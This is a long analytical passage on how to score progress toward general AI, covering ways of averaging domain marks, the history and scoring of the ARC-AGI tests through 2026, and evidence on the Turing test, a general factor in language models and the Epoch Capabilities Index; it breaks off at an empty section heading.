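GPT-5's marks out of ten in the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues are 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3. The zero is for long-term memory storage. The *arithmetic mean*, which is the sum of the marks divided by ten, is 5.7, or 57%. The *geometric mean*, which is the tenth root of the product of the marks, is 0% because the zero makes the whole product zero.

If GPT-5 gained a single mark for storage, its arithmetic mean would rise to 58% and its geometric mean to about 49% (the product of its ten scores would be 7,257,600, whose tenth root is about 4.85). A second mark would raise the geometric mean by only another three or four percentage points.

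With an arithmetic mean, a mark gained in one domain fully makes up for a mark lost in any other, whereas a geometric mean depends on the proportion by which each mark changes. If the improved GPT-5's storage mark doubled from 1 to 2 and its mathematics mark halved from 10 to 5, its geometric mean would stay the same, but its arithmetic mean would drop from 58% to 54%. A designer who thinks no strength can make up for any weakness should use the lowest mark as the total.

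How far one ability can make up for another depends on the work. Good planning is of little use on a long project if the system forgets the plan or what it has already done, but a long context window can replace lasting memory on a short one. Hendrycks and colleagues compare intelligence to an engine held back by its weakest components, which fits poorly with their choice of an arithmetic mean.

The geometric mean also has a weakness, because it depends heavily on how the designer divides up the abilities. If Hendrycks and colleagues had combined memory storage and retrieval into one domain, GPT-5 would have scored 4 out of 20 for memory, instead of 0 out of 10 for storage and 4 out of 10 for retrieval. With nine equally weighted domains, its geometric mean would be about 54% instead of 0%, while its arithmetic mean would rise only from 57% to 61%.

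### The coherence measure

Fourati avoids choosing one mean by averaging over a whole family of them. For scores s₁ to sₙ, each between 0 and 1, the *generalized mean* is:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, the generalized mean is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and when p is −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalises weak scores even more. For two scores of 0.9 and 0.1, these means are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.18. Fourati averages the generalized mean over all p from −1 to 1 by taking the area under its curve and dividing by 2, the width of the range.

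| | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Average over the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

GPT-5's arithmetic mean is 58% here because Fourati used the first version of the marks. Joining its five points with straight lines gives an area of 47.5, and half of that is 23.75, close to the published 24%.

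A geometric mean that includes a zero should be zero, but the score for p = 0 is 16% because Fourati replaces every zero with a floor of one millionth. Fourati describes this floor as too small to affect the domain scores, but it does affect the total. With the newer marks, which add up to 57%, the total is about 23% with a floor of one millionth and about 36% with a floor of one hundredth. The storage tests cannot be used to determine which floor is more accurate, because a system that fails them all could have either level of memory.

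The coherence measure is also sensitive to a single mark, though somewhat less than the geometric mean. The next table shows the results of all three methods on GPT-5's newer marks when only the storage mark changes. The last column uses Fourati's floor.

| Storage mark | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Coherence measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 0% | 23% |
| 1 | 58% | 49% | 48% |
| 3 | 60% | 54% | 54% |

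Fourati runs a similar simulation, raising storage to 3 marks, and takes the large gain as a sign that fixing one critical weakness can make a system much more robust. That may be true, but the simulation is no evidence for it, because the formula would produce the same gain however much or little storage contributed to the system's actual work.

To support the measure, Fourati compares it with results on difficult reasoning tests. GPT-5 Pro scored roughly 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to GPT-5's 24% on the measure than to its arithmetic mean of 58%. GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. This is weak support because a model's score on a puzzle test depends on how hard the designers made the puzzles. An easier set could have matched the arithmetic mean just as well.

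Fourati also observes that Hendrycks and colleagues let strengths offset weaknesses *within* each domain. GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning falls to 19% under a weighted geometric mean, because GPT-5 scored zero on the card-sorting skill, which is worth a tenth of the domain. Fourati therefore considers even 24% an upper bound. But if designers applied the geometric mean to finer and finer skills, a single failure could pull almost anyone's score towards zero. A tone-deaf adult would do very badly in auditory processing, no matter how well they understood speech.

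### When to publish a profile

A total score can safely rank two systems when one is at least as good as the other in every domain. GPT-5 matched or beat GPT-4 in all ten domains, so none of these means puts GPT-4 ahead. The size of GPT-5's lead depends on the measure, and is 30 points by the arithmetic mean of Hendrycks and colleagues and 17 by Fourati's measure.

When two systems each outscore the other on at least one test, their ranking can depend on which mean is used. A system with marks of 9 and 1 beats a system with marks of 4 and 4 on the arithmetic mean, by 5 to 4, but loses on the geometric mean, by 3 to 4. Testers should then publish the profile of marks instead of a combined score. They should also do this when readers want to know whether a system suits a particular job, or when any mark is at or near zero, because the combined score will then mostly reflect how the formula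 treats that mark.

A yes-or-no decision doesn't require a total score. A tester can set a minimum for each faculty before seeing the results, such as the human median in DeepMind's protocol. When a single number is unavoidable, as on a chart of progress over many years, the tester should publish the weights, the type of mean and any floor with it, so that readers can recalculate it under other assumptions. Fourati recommends publishing both the arithmetic mean and the coherence measure, and accepts that no single number can capture intelligence.

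## A worked case: the ARC-AGI tests from 2019 to December 2026

Chollet's definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency has been tested for longer than most other definitions. He published the first ARC-AGI test alongside the definition in 2019. ARC Prize, the foundation he started with Mike Knoop, released a second version in March 2025 and a third in March 2026. All three consist of puzzles that require only core knowledge, such as the assumption that objects persist when they move. AI systems have now nearly solved all three, so the series also shows what happens to milestones after machines reach them.

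### ARC-AGI-1: inferring a rule from examples

Each task in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of grids. The grids have up to 30 by 30 cells, in ten colours, and the same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. In an easy task, the first grid might contain closed outlines, and the second the same outlines filled with yellow. The test-taker has to infer the rule and draw the result for a new grid. Each task has its own rule, so remembering the answers to other tasks doesn't help, and there are too few examples for ordinary statistical learning.

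According to ARC Prize's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people need about 30 seconds per task on average. Two people who tried the private test tasks scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every one.

The winners of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private tasks with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. Programs of this kind dominated for the next three years, while language models trained on ever more text improved little. Two methods changed this in 2024. The first, test-time training, adjusts a model's weights on each new task's examples before the model answers, and it raised the competition's best score to 53.5%. The second lets a model reason at length before answering. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (Chollet, 2024) reported that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% within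 the leaderboard's cost limit and 87.5% with far more computation. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 98.5%.

ARC Prize says ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark at the time to pinpoint when leading AI systems began to reason. ARC Prize is praising its own test, but the timing fits. Scores stayed low for years as models grew larger, then rose when models began to reason.

### ARC-AGI-2 and the rise from 24% to 91%

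ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids and made the rules harder. A task might require several steps in the right order, or include symbols to interpret, such as a key in one corner that pairs shapes with colours. More than 400 untrained people tried the tasks, and ARC Prize kept only the tasks that at least two people had solved independently. People needed about 300 seconds per task, ten times as long as on ARC-AGI-1.

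The prize competition runs offline on limited hardware, so entrants can't send the puzzles to a company's largest model. ARC Prize reported that the best of 1,455 teams in 2025 solved 24% of the private tasks, at 20 cents per task. The grand prize required 85%. The winners were two NVIDIA researchers who had fine-tuned a small model with 4 billion parameters. The news site Paktechstan reported that four teams passed 85% in ARC Prize's results of 4 December 2026. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%.

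Systems without those limits reached that level sooner. In December 2025 the startup Poetiq reached 75% on the public tasks by running GPT-5.2 with its own prompts and code, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). In ARC Prize's table of results, OpenAI's best score was 92.5% in July 2026 and 95.8% in November.

It is hard to tell how much of this rise came from better learning, because ARC puzzles are easy to generate. A developer can have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. After millions of such puzzles, few rules in the hidden test would be new to the model, even if it had never seen the test. Under Chollet's definition, skill gained this way would reflect more experience rather than greater intelligence.

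ARC Prize believes this has happened to the first two versions, "either incidentally or intentionally". Its evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, with a prompt that mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor any colours, yet its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as ARC-AGI does. Its training data almost certainly included ARC material, though this doesn't establish that anyone had trained it on manufactured puzzles.

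The 2025 winners openly used synthetic puzzles, along with test-time training, and still solved only 24%, so synthetic data was not enough, at least for a model of that size. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a very different entry from the 2026 competition, which runs a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters. Several agents independently write and test programs that turn the first grid into the second, then another agent inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The best submission scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, using four graphics processors for twelve hours. Frieder also trained one submission by reinforcement learning on records of the agents' earlier work, but attributes the results to many complementary choices rather than any one. Entrants in 2026 could start from a much stronger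 general-purpose model, which probably accounts for a good part of the improvement since 2025.

A far smaller entry suggests that high scores can come from specialising in the puzzles. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, well above the winning score of 2025. A model that small can hold little general knowledge, so it must have relied on skills specific to this kind of puzzle. If such a narrow system can score 35%, that score can't serve as a milestone towards general intelligence.

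### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

The third version replaced the static puzzles with turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press one of up to five keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. A player might press a key, see a block move, notice that it stops at some colours and passes through others, and guess that it has to reach a matching shape. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Besides inferring rules, the player now has to explore, work out the goal and plan a route to it.

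ARC Prize tried to make these games hard to win by luck or imitation. The winning program in a 2025 preview competition predicted which actions would change the picture and tried those. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games, mostly by searching. For the full version, ARC Prize wanted random play to win a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, though it allowed a higher rate on introductory levels. Random play wins the first level of the game ls20 once in 355 attempts.

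Only 25 of the 135 games are public. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one, which gave developers far more to copy. The private games are also harder than the public ones and mostly work differently. ARC Prize uses 55 private games to test companies' models over the internet and keeps the other 55 for the offline competition.

For the human baseline, ARC Prize invited members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco and paid them about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. About ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them completed it at their first attempt. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summarised the result as a score of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI.

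The 100% means that at least one person could complete each game, not that a typical person could. The figures in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* cover 342 attempts at the public games. In 145 of them (42%), the player completed the whole game. All ten people who tried the game r11l completed it, but only 2 of 14 completed bp35. A machine that matched the average tester would have scored far below 100%.

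### How a level gets its score

A system's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. Reasoning does not count as an action, so a model can think for as long as it likes between moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the formula for a completed level:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

The human figure is the median among people who completed that level, so those who gave up don't affect it. If the median is 10 actions, a machine that takes 10 scores 100%, and one that takes 20 scores 25%. A machine that takes fewer actions than the median can score at most 115% for a level.

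The game score weights each level by its number, so the fifth level counts five times as much as the first. Suppose a system plays a five-level game as follows.

| Level | Human actions | AI actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 100% | 3 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 25% | 4 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0% | 5 | 0.0 |

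The game score is 5.5 ÷ 15, or about 37%. A system that completes only the first four levels can score at most 10 ÷ 15, or 67%, however efficiently it plays them. The total score is the average over all games.

ARC Prize squares the ratio to separate nearly human play from clumsy play, but squaring also makes low scores ambiguous. A system that completed every level of every game with three times as many actions as people would score 11%. A system that played a few games perfectly and completed no levels in the others might get the same score. Anyone using the score as a milestone also needs the share of levels completed.

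In April 2026 ARC Prize changed two scoring rules. It changed the human baseline from the second-most efficient player to the median, because in at least one level an unlucky early choice could make the old baseline impossible to match. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that one slow level would not spoil the score for an otherwise excellent game. Scores rose by about half a percentage point, which was a small change but equal to the best model's entire score at the time.

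### From less than 1% to 100%

The table gives scores on the private games that ARC Prize uses to test companies' models. The last column shows results with a second harness, which ARC Prize introduced in September.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
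| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The models also changed how they played. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes how Opus 5 translated games into algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections. GPT-6 Astra wrote the rules of each game as logical statements and invented a shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, a result that blind search could not have produced.

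The offline competition lagged behind. Tufa Labs won it with 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 went unclaimed.

### The dispute over two settings

A model playing one of these games receives a new request for each action, and the harness controls how much of the model's earlier work is included. Under the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from earlier requests. When the record grows too long, the model continues from a condensed version. Developers call this condensing *compaction*.

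The second harness followed a complaint from OpenAI, whose staff could not understand why GPT-5.6 Sol solved open problems in mathematics but scored 7.8% on simple games. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders report, from the records of its play, that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, including those recording the model's early moves.

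Bigio and Sanders turned on retained reasoning and compaction, both of which OpenAI uses in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex. Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced a sixth as much text. They estimated that the average human tester had scored 48% on the same games. They argued that every benchmark also measures choices about settings and prompts, and that people who run benchmarks should use the same settings and prompts as customers.

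This did not put Sol ahead of Opus 5, because Opus 5 scored its 30.2% on the harder private games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it excludes provider-specific settings from its official scores to keep comparisons fair.

ARC Prize also had an older reason to distrust harnesses. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built one around Claude Opus 4.6 while they had access to only a few of the games. It raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. When people who know some of the games design a harness, the score partly measures their own intelligence. This objection is valid for the Duke harness but applies only weakly to retained reasoning, which contains no information about the games. Since September, ARC Prize has reported both scores.

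### Which score measures the model's intelligence

With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. With the adapter, it scored 98.4% at medium and 98.6% at maximum. So even at medium effort, it could learn nearly all the games if it could use its earlier thinking. Under the standard harness, much of the extra effort presumably went into repeating reasoning it had already done.

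The human testers kept their memories between moves. A person who forgot every thought after each key press would also do badly, and the result would not be a fair measure of their ability to learn. The adapter score is therefore better for comparing a machine with people. It also fits ARC Prize's expectations, since the technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the most general ideas from harness research will be built into the companies' models, as step-by-step reasoning was.

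The standard score measures a narrower ability, how well a model manages with notes alone, and it lowers some models' results more than others'. Without the adapter, Fable 5.2 loses about 17 points, GPT-6.2 Astra 30 and Gemini 4 Argon 48. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so removing it puts them in a situation they were not trained for. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the standard harness but trails it by 2 with the adapter. The standard score is still useful for comparing the leading models, because their adapter scores are now too close to 100% to separate them.

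Neither score accounts for the time or computing spent choosing actions. ARC Prize considered counting data, time, computing and risk separately, but made what its technical paper calls the "opinionated decision" to use the number of actions as a proxy for all of them. Astra learned from fewer moves than most people did, but its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $14 per game, based on about nine games per session, plus $5 for each game they completed.

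### Progress or a moving target

ARC Prize says the series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI. Its designers look for tasks that people can do and leading systems can't, build a test from them, and start again when systems catch up. Each gap has closed faster than the last. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years. ARC-AGI-2 lasted about one year, judging by The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, which described it and ARC-AGI-1 as effectively saturated by March 2026. ARC-AGI-3 lasted just over five months.

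One can object that if designers choose tasks because current systems fail at them, the first score is guaranteed to be low, whatever the state of AI. A score of 0.26% then partly reflects the choice of tasks. Scores from different versions also can't be compared on one scale. In March 2026, leading systems solved most of ARC-AGI-2 but almost none of ARC-AGI-3, though they had not become less intelligent. And a machine that completes one version never reaches an endpoint, because another version follows.

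The organisers call the gap "definitionally a moving target", and they warned when ARC-AGI-3 launched that saturating it would not be "proof of achieving AGI". ARC Prize called Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but pointed out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

The record is evidence against the charge that ARC's designers moved the goal to deny a machine its success. The definition has stayed the same, and only the tests have changed. ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-2 in the same article as o3's success on the first version, and it previewed ARC-AGI-3 in July 2025, months before a score of just 24% won the ARC-AGI-2 competition. It also set the 85% threshold in advance and paid out when four teams passed it.

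Each version is therefore a fair milestone by itself. The series is much less useful for judging how far away general intelligence is, because nobody knows how many gaps remain or how quickly the next one will close. A low score on a new version shows that a gap exists but very little about its size. Anyone who concluded from GPT-5.5's 0.4% in May 2026 that machines were decades from learning like people would have had to reconsider by September.

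ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Paktechstan's report, it will address an "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas. ARC Prize says current systems can work through open problems exhaustively once someone has formalised them, and gives the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example. It considers inventing new ideas a further ability.

This could break with the method of the first three versions. Untrained people could solve those puzzles within minutes, so a machine that failed them evidently lacked an ordinary ability. But most people rarely have an important new idea. If ordinary people can't pass ARC-AGI-4 either, a machine that fails it may still be as general as they are. To keep measuring the remaining gap between people and machines, the designers will need to ask for inventions small enough for an ordinary person to make in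 one sitting.

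## Checking whether passing a step means progress

AI systems have nearly solved three ARC-AGI tests, yet people still disagree about how much closer machines are to general intelligence. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, suggested why intermediate tests might never settle such disagreements. If they were right, nobody could derive useful milestones from any of the definitions.

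### The argument that intermediate tests cannot work

In 2014, Goertzel again pointed out that researchers agree more readily on tests for human-level intelligence than on tests for being a quarter or half of the way there. Some thought only a system well on its way to human-level intelligence could pass the coffee test or learn an arbitrary video game. Others expected someone to find a narrow trick for each test.

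The proposed explanation has two premises. The first is *cognitive synergy*, the idea that human-level intelligence depends on several components that help one another. If it takes ten, a system with eight might be badly impaired, and one with six might do hardly anything. The second premise is that for any given task, someone can build a program that is simpler than any six of the components and does the task much better than they would. Goertzel and Wigmore find this plausible because a component that has to cooperate with nine others must be more flexible than one that works alone, which makes it harder to build. They say this matches their experience with OpenCog, their own AI project.

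They call the combination "tricky cognitive synergy". If it holds, a narrow program will beat a partly built general intelligence on every test, so a high score is misleading evidence of progress and a low score doesn't show a lack of it. They conclude that developers should not worry much about impressive interim results, because a partly built system, like two thirds of a brain, may not be much use.

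This conclusion is convenient for anyone whose project has no results, because a project two thirds finished would look just like one making no progress. Goertzel and Wigmore deny that they want to avoid testing, and say that they have proved nothing. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) later restated the idea in category theory, a branch of mathematics, but only as a step towards proving theorems about it.

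### What language models did to the premises

If cognitive synergy works as in the example, scores should stay near zero until almost every component is in place and then rise sharply. Language models improved much more gradually. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 126 (March 2023), Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 (June 2024), GPT-5 at 150 (August 2025) and Claude Fable 5 at 162 (June 2026). The best scores rose faster once reasoning models arrived in September 2024, at 14 points a year compared with 6 for models without reasoning, but models did not suddenly go from useless to competent. GPT-5 was also very useful even though it scored zero on memory storage, which looks like a whole component.

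The evidence also goes against the premise about narrow programs, at least as a claim about every task. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* notes that models trained only to predict the next word of fairly unfiltered web text overtook specialised programs at many language tasks.

A commenter on the 2011 post proposed text compression as a test that nobody could cheat. Goertzel replied that tweaking existing methods would bring small gains, that dramatic gains would be extremely hard, and that intermediate progress "may not be feasible". Language models have since made that intermediate progress, because their skill at predicting text also lets them compress it.

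A weaker version of the argument still holds. GPT-6 Astra's results with the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses showed that one missing part can hide much of a system's ability. Narrow programs also beat general ones on some tests, including one that people once took very seriously.

### Chess

Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess without a general ability to plan, judge or learn. Chess had seemed a good milestone because people need those abilities to master it.

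Chess skill had been evidence of intelligence only because the players were human. Similarly, DeepMind's AlphaGo became superhuman at go, but, as Epoch AI puts it, "it was nonsense to ask it to do anything else." Chess therefore fits Goertzel and Wigmore's premise about narrow programs. Progress in chess produced better chess programs but gave almost no information about how far away general intelligence was.

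### The Turing test

Alan Turing's 1950 test was meant to be much broader. An interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, both trying to seem human, and the machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably tell which is the person. Turing thought the conversation could cover "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour", so a narrow program should have failed.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the test with 126 students and 158 online workers. Each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. Some models received only brief instructions to seem human, while others received a *persona*, a detailed description of a character to play. The table shows how often interrogators mistook the AI system for the person over 1,023 games.

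| System | Persona | Chosen as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators were paying attention, because a machine could also reach 50% if everyone guessed. The interrogators usually saw through ELIZA, and they picked GPT-4.5 with a persona as the human significantly more often than the real person. So the result establishes that a model can pass for a stranger in a short online chat.

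Passing the Turing test is weak evidence of intelligence. GPT-4.5's success rate doubled when it played a 19-year-old who liked video games, usually replied in fewer than five words, and did not have or pretend to have wide knowledge of the world. Playing this character did not improve its ability to reason. GPT-4o, which can write essays and computer programs, did no better than ELIZA. Some people thought ELIZA was the human because its replies were rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect from an AI.

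The interrogators' questions explain much of this. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the best clues that a witness was human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness, and that intelligence is no longer the main obstacle to seeming human. They also argue that simple tricks can't fully explain the result, because in every game the machine had to seem more human than an actual person. That is a fair defence of the imitation's quality, but imitating a teenager who says little requires few of the abilities Turing hoped to test.

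A version in Finnish had a similar outcome. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) tested whether a less widely spoken language and local culture would help judges identify the machine. Judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. The model met the criterion that the researchers had set in advance. But judges with a true accuracy of 60% would still get 17 or fewer of 33 decided verdicts right about one time in five.

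### Whether machine abilities rise together

Chess and the Turing test are single tests, and a shortcut that works on one test may not work on another. If a system's scores on many different tests tend to rise together, a high score on one should be better evidence of general ability. Psychologists found this pattern in people and called the common factor g.

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for the same pattern in language models. They started with 3,862 models from a public repository and removed near-copies until 591 were left. The models took twelve tests of reasoning, specialist knowledge, reading and mathematics. Every pair of tests correlated positively. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for tests taken by people. One general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in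 scores.

Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower factors beneath the general one, matching the four kinds of test, but that model failed. They found only one narrower factor, which combined knowledge with reading. They suggest that the general factor was so strong partly because machines don't get tired, so the tests could be very long and therefore very reliable. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The tests also contained only text, and a set with spatial puzzles might have shown a weaker general factor.

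Ilić and Gignac hesitate to call the factor intelligence. A student who has studied hard for every subject will do well in all the exams, and so will a student who learns quickly, so the correlations alone can't distinguish achievement from intelligence. Language models have read an enormous amount about nearly every subject in the tests. Ilić and Gignac therefore use the term "artificial general ability" and leave open whether the factor reflects achievement or intelligence.

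Later studies also found a strong common factor, but they used different methods, so their percentages are only roughly comparable. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) interprets its result as a weakness of current testing, because many differently named benchmarks seem to measure the same thing.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variation due to the first factor |
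|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About half |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90%, or 77% after allowing for release date |

Even the number of factors can depend on the choice of tests and methods. The *ADELE technical blog* points out that a 2023 analysis by Burnell and others found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found one.

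Release dates can inflate these figures. Epoch AI warns that two benchmarks will rank models in the same order if the models were made years apart, whatever the benchmarks measure. In Krakauer's data, release date alone explained 47% to 72% of the variation in scores on each benchmark. The common factor shrank when he removed this trend but remained large.

Krakauer then removed the common factor and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. He takes this as evidence of specialisation hidden beneath the general factor, but removing the factor would produce nearly the same average by itself. The five tests depended almost equally on the common factor, so what is left after its removal must add up to about zero for each model. A model that is above expectation on one test is then below it on others, and with five tests the average correlation comes to about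 −0.25. The pairings that remained are more informative. Competition mathematics went with advanced science questions, and school arithmetic went with writing code, though with 19 models even this is tentative.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index turns this common factor into a scale. It addresses the problem that no single benchmark covers the whole period, because old ones are too easy for new models and new ones are too hard for old models.

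Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. It is a form of item response theory in which whole benchmarks take the place of single questions:

score ÷ (1 − score) = e^(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α, like a question's discrimination, determines how sharply scores rise with capability. Ho and colleagues fitted these quantities to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

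Suppose that on three benchmarks, each ten-point increase in capability multiplies the ratio on the left by four. This gives the following expected scores.

| Model's capability | Easy benchmark (difficulty 120) | Medium benchmark (140) | Hard benchmark (160) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 50% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 140 | 94% | 50% | 6% |
| 160 | 99.6% | 94% | 50% |

The two stronger models score almost the same on the easy benchmark, as do the two weaker models on the hard one. If the weakest model took only the easy benchmark and the strongest took only the hard one, we could still compare them through the middle model's results on both.

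The numbers are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum. Epoch AI says a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that, as with IQ, the equal spacing comes from the assumptions of the statistical model. The choice of scale also affects the case against cognitive synergy, because a different scale could make the same progress look more or less smooth. But it could not change the order of the models, or the fact that many of them fall between the weakest and the strongest.

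### What a good fit proves

Ho and colleagues assume that one number can capture a model's capability, though they acknowledge that this is not true. Predictions based on this assumption still worked well, explaining on average 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

A fit this good shows that the index is a reasonable summary of the existing tests, but not why the scores rise together. Epoch AI distinguishes two possible worlds in which the benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on every task, so developers who improve it improve everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each because customers want all of them.

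The difference matters for milestones because almost any hard test is a sign of general progress in the deep world, while a better score in the contingent world shows only that somebody worked on that kind of task. Abilities that nobody is paying to develop may not have improved.

The index's errors are slight evidence for the contingent world. After the general factor, the next largest pattern in Epoch's data was skill at carrying out computer tasks combined with relative weakness at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch's analyst called it "Claudiness" because the models that showed it most were all Anthropic's. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not also become exceptional at mathematics. However, the pattern is only borderline significant.

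The Turing test offers another small comparison. Llama 3.1 405B and the version of GPT-4o that Jones and Bergen used both score 129 on Epoch's index, and GPT-4.5 scores 138. Without a persona, Llama passed for human about as often as GPT-4.5 and much more often than GPT-4o, so the index does not capture well what a model needs to seem human.

A common factor also doesn't show how close the abilities are to human level. If five models scored 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90% in mathematics and 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5% at running a project, the two sets of scores would correlate perfectly, and one factor would explain all the variation in them. Yet even the best model, which excels at mathematics, would be hopeless at running a project.

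### Verifiable and open-ended work

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe such a gap in current systems, a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check, such as most coding problems, and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the resulting papers. Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work also suggest such a gap.

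Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, replies that AI can be worse at tasks that are hard to check and still be improving at them. On a benchmark of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. On a test of judging arguments in philosophy and AI safety, models have improved steadily for three years and would match experts in 2028 if the trend continued. Todd estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on hard-to-check tasks.

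Both positions fit the evidence of a common factor, because two abilities can rise together with a wide gap between them. Todd's examples are good evidence that open-ended abilities are improving, but they don't show that the gap is closing, since 16% is far below what the same models achieve in mathematics. The examples also come from tests that can be scored, so they probably leave out the work that is hardest to check. For now, a milestone in verifiable work is poor evidence about open-ended work at the same date.

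### Four checks on a test

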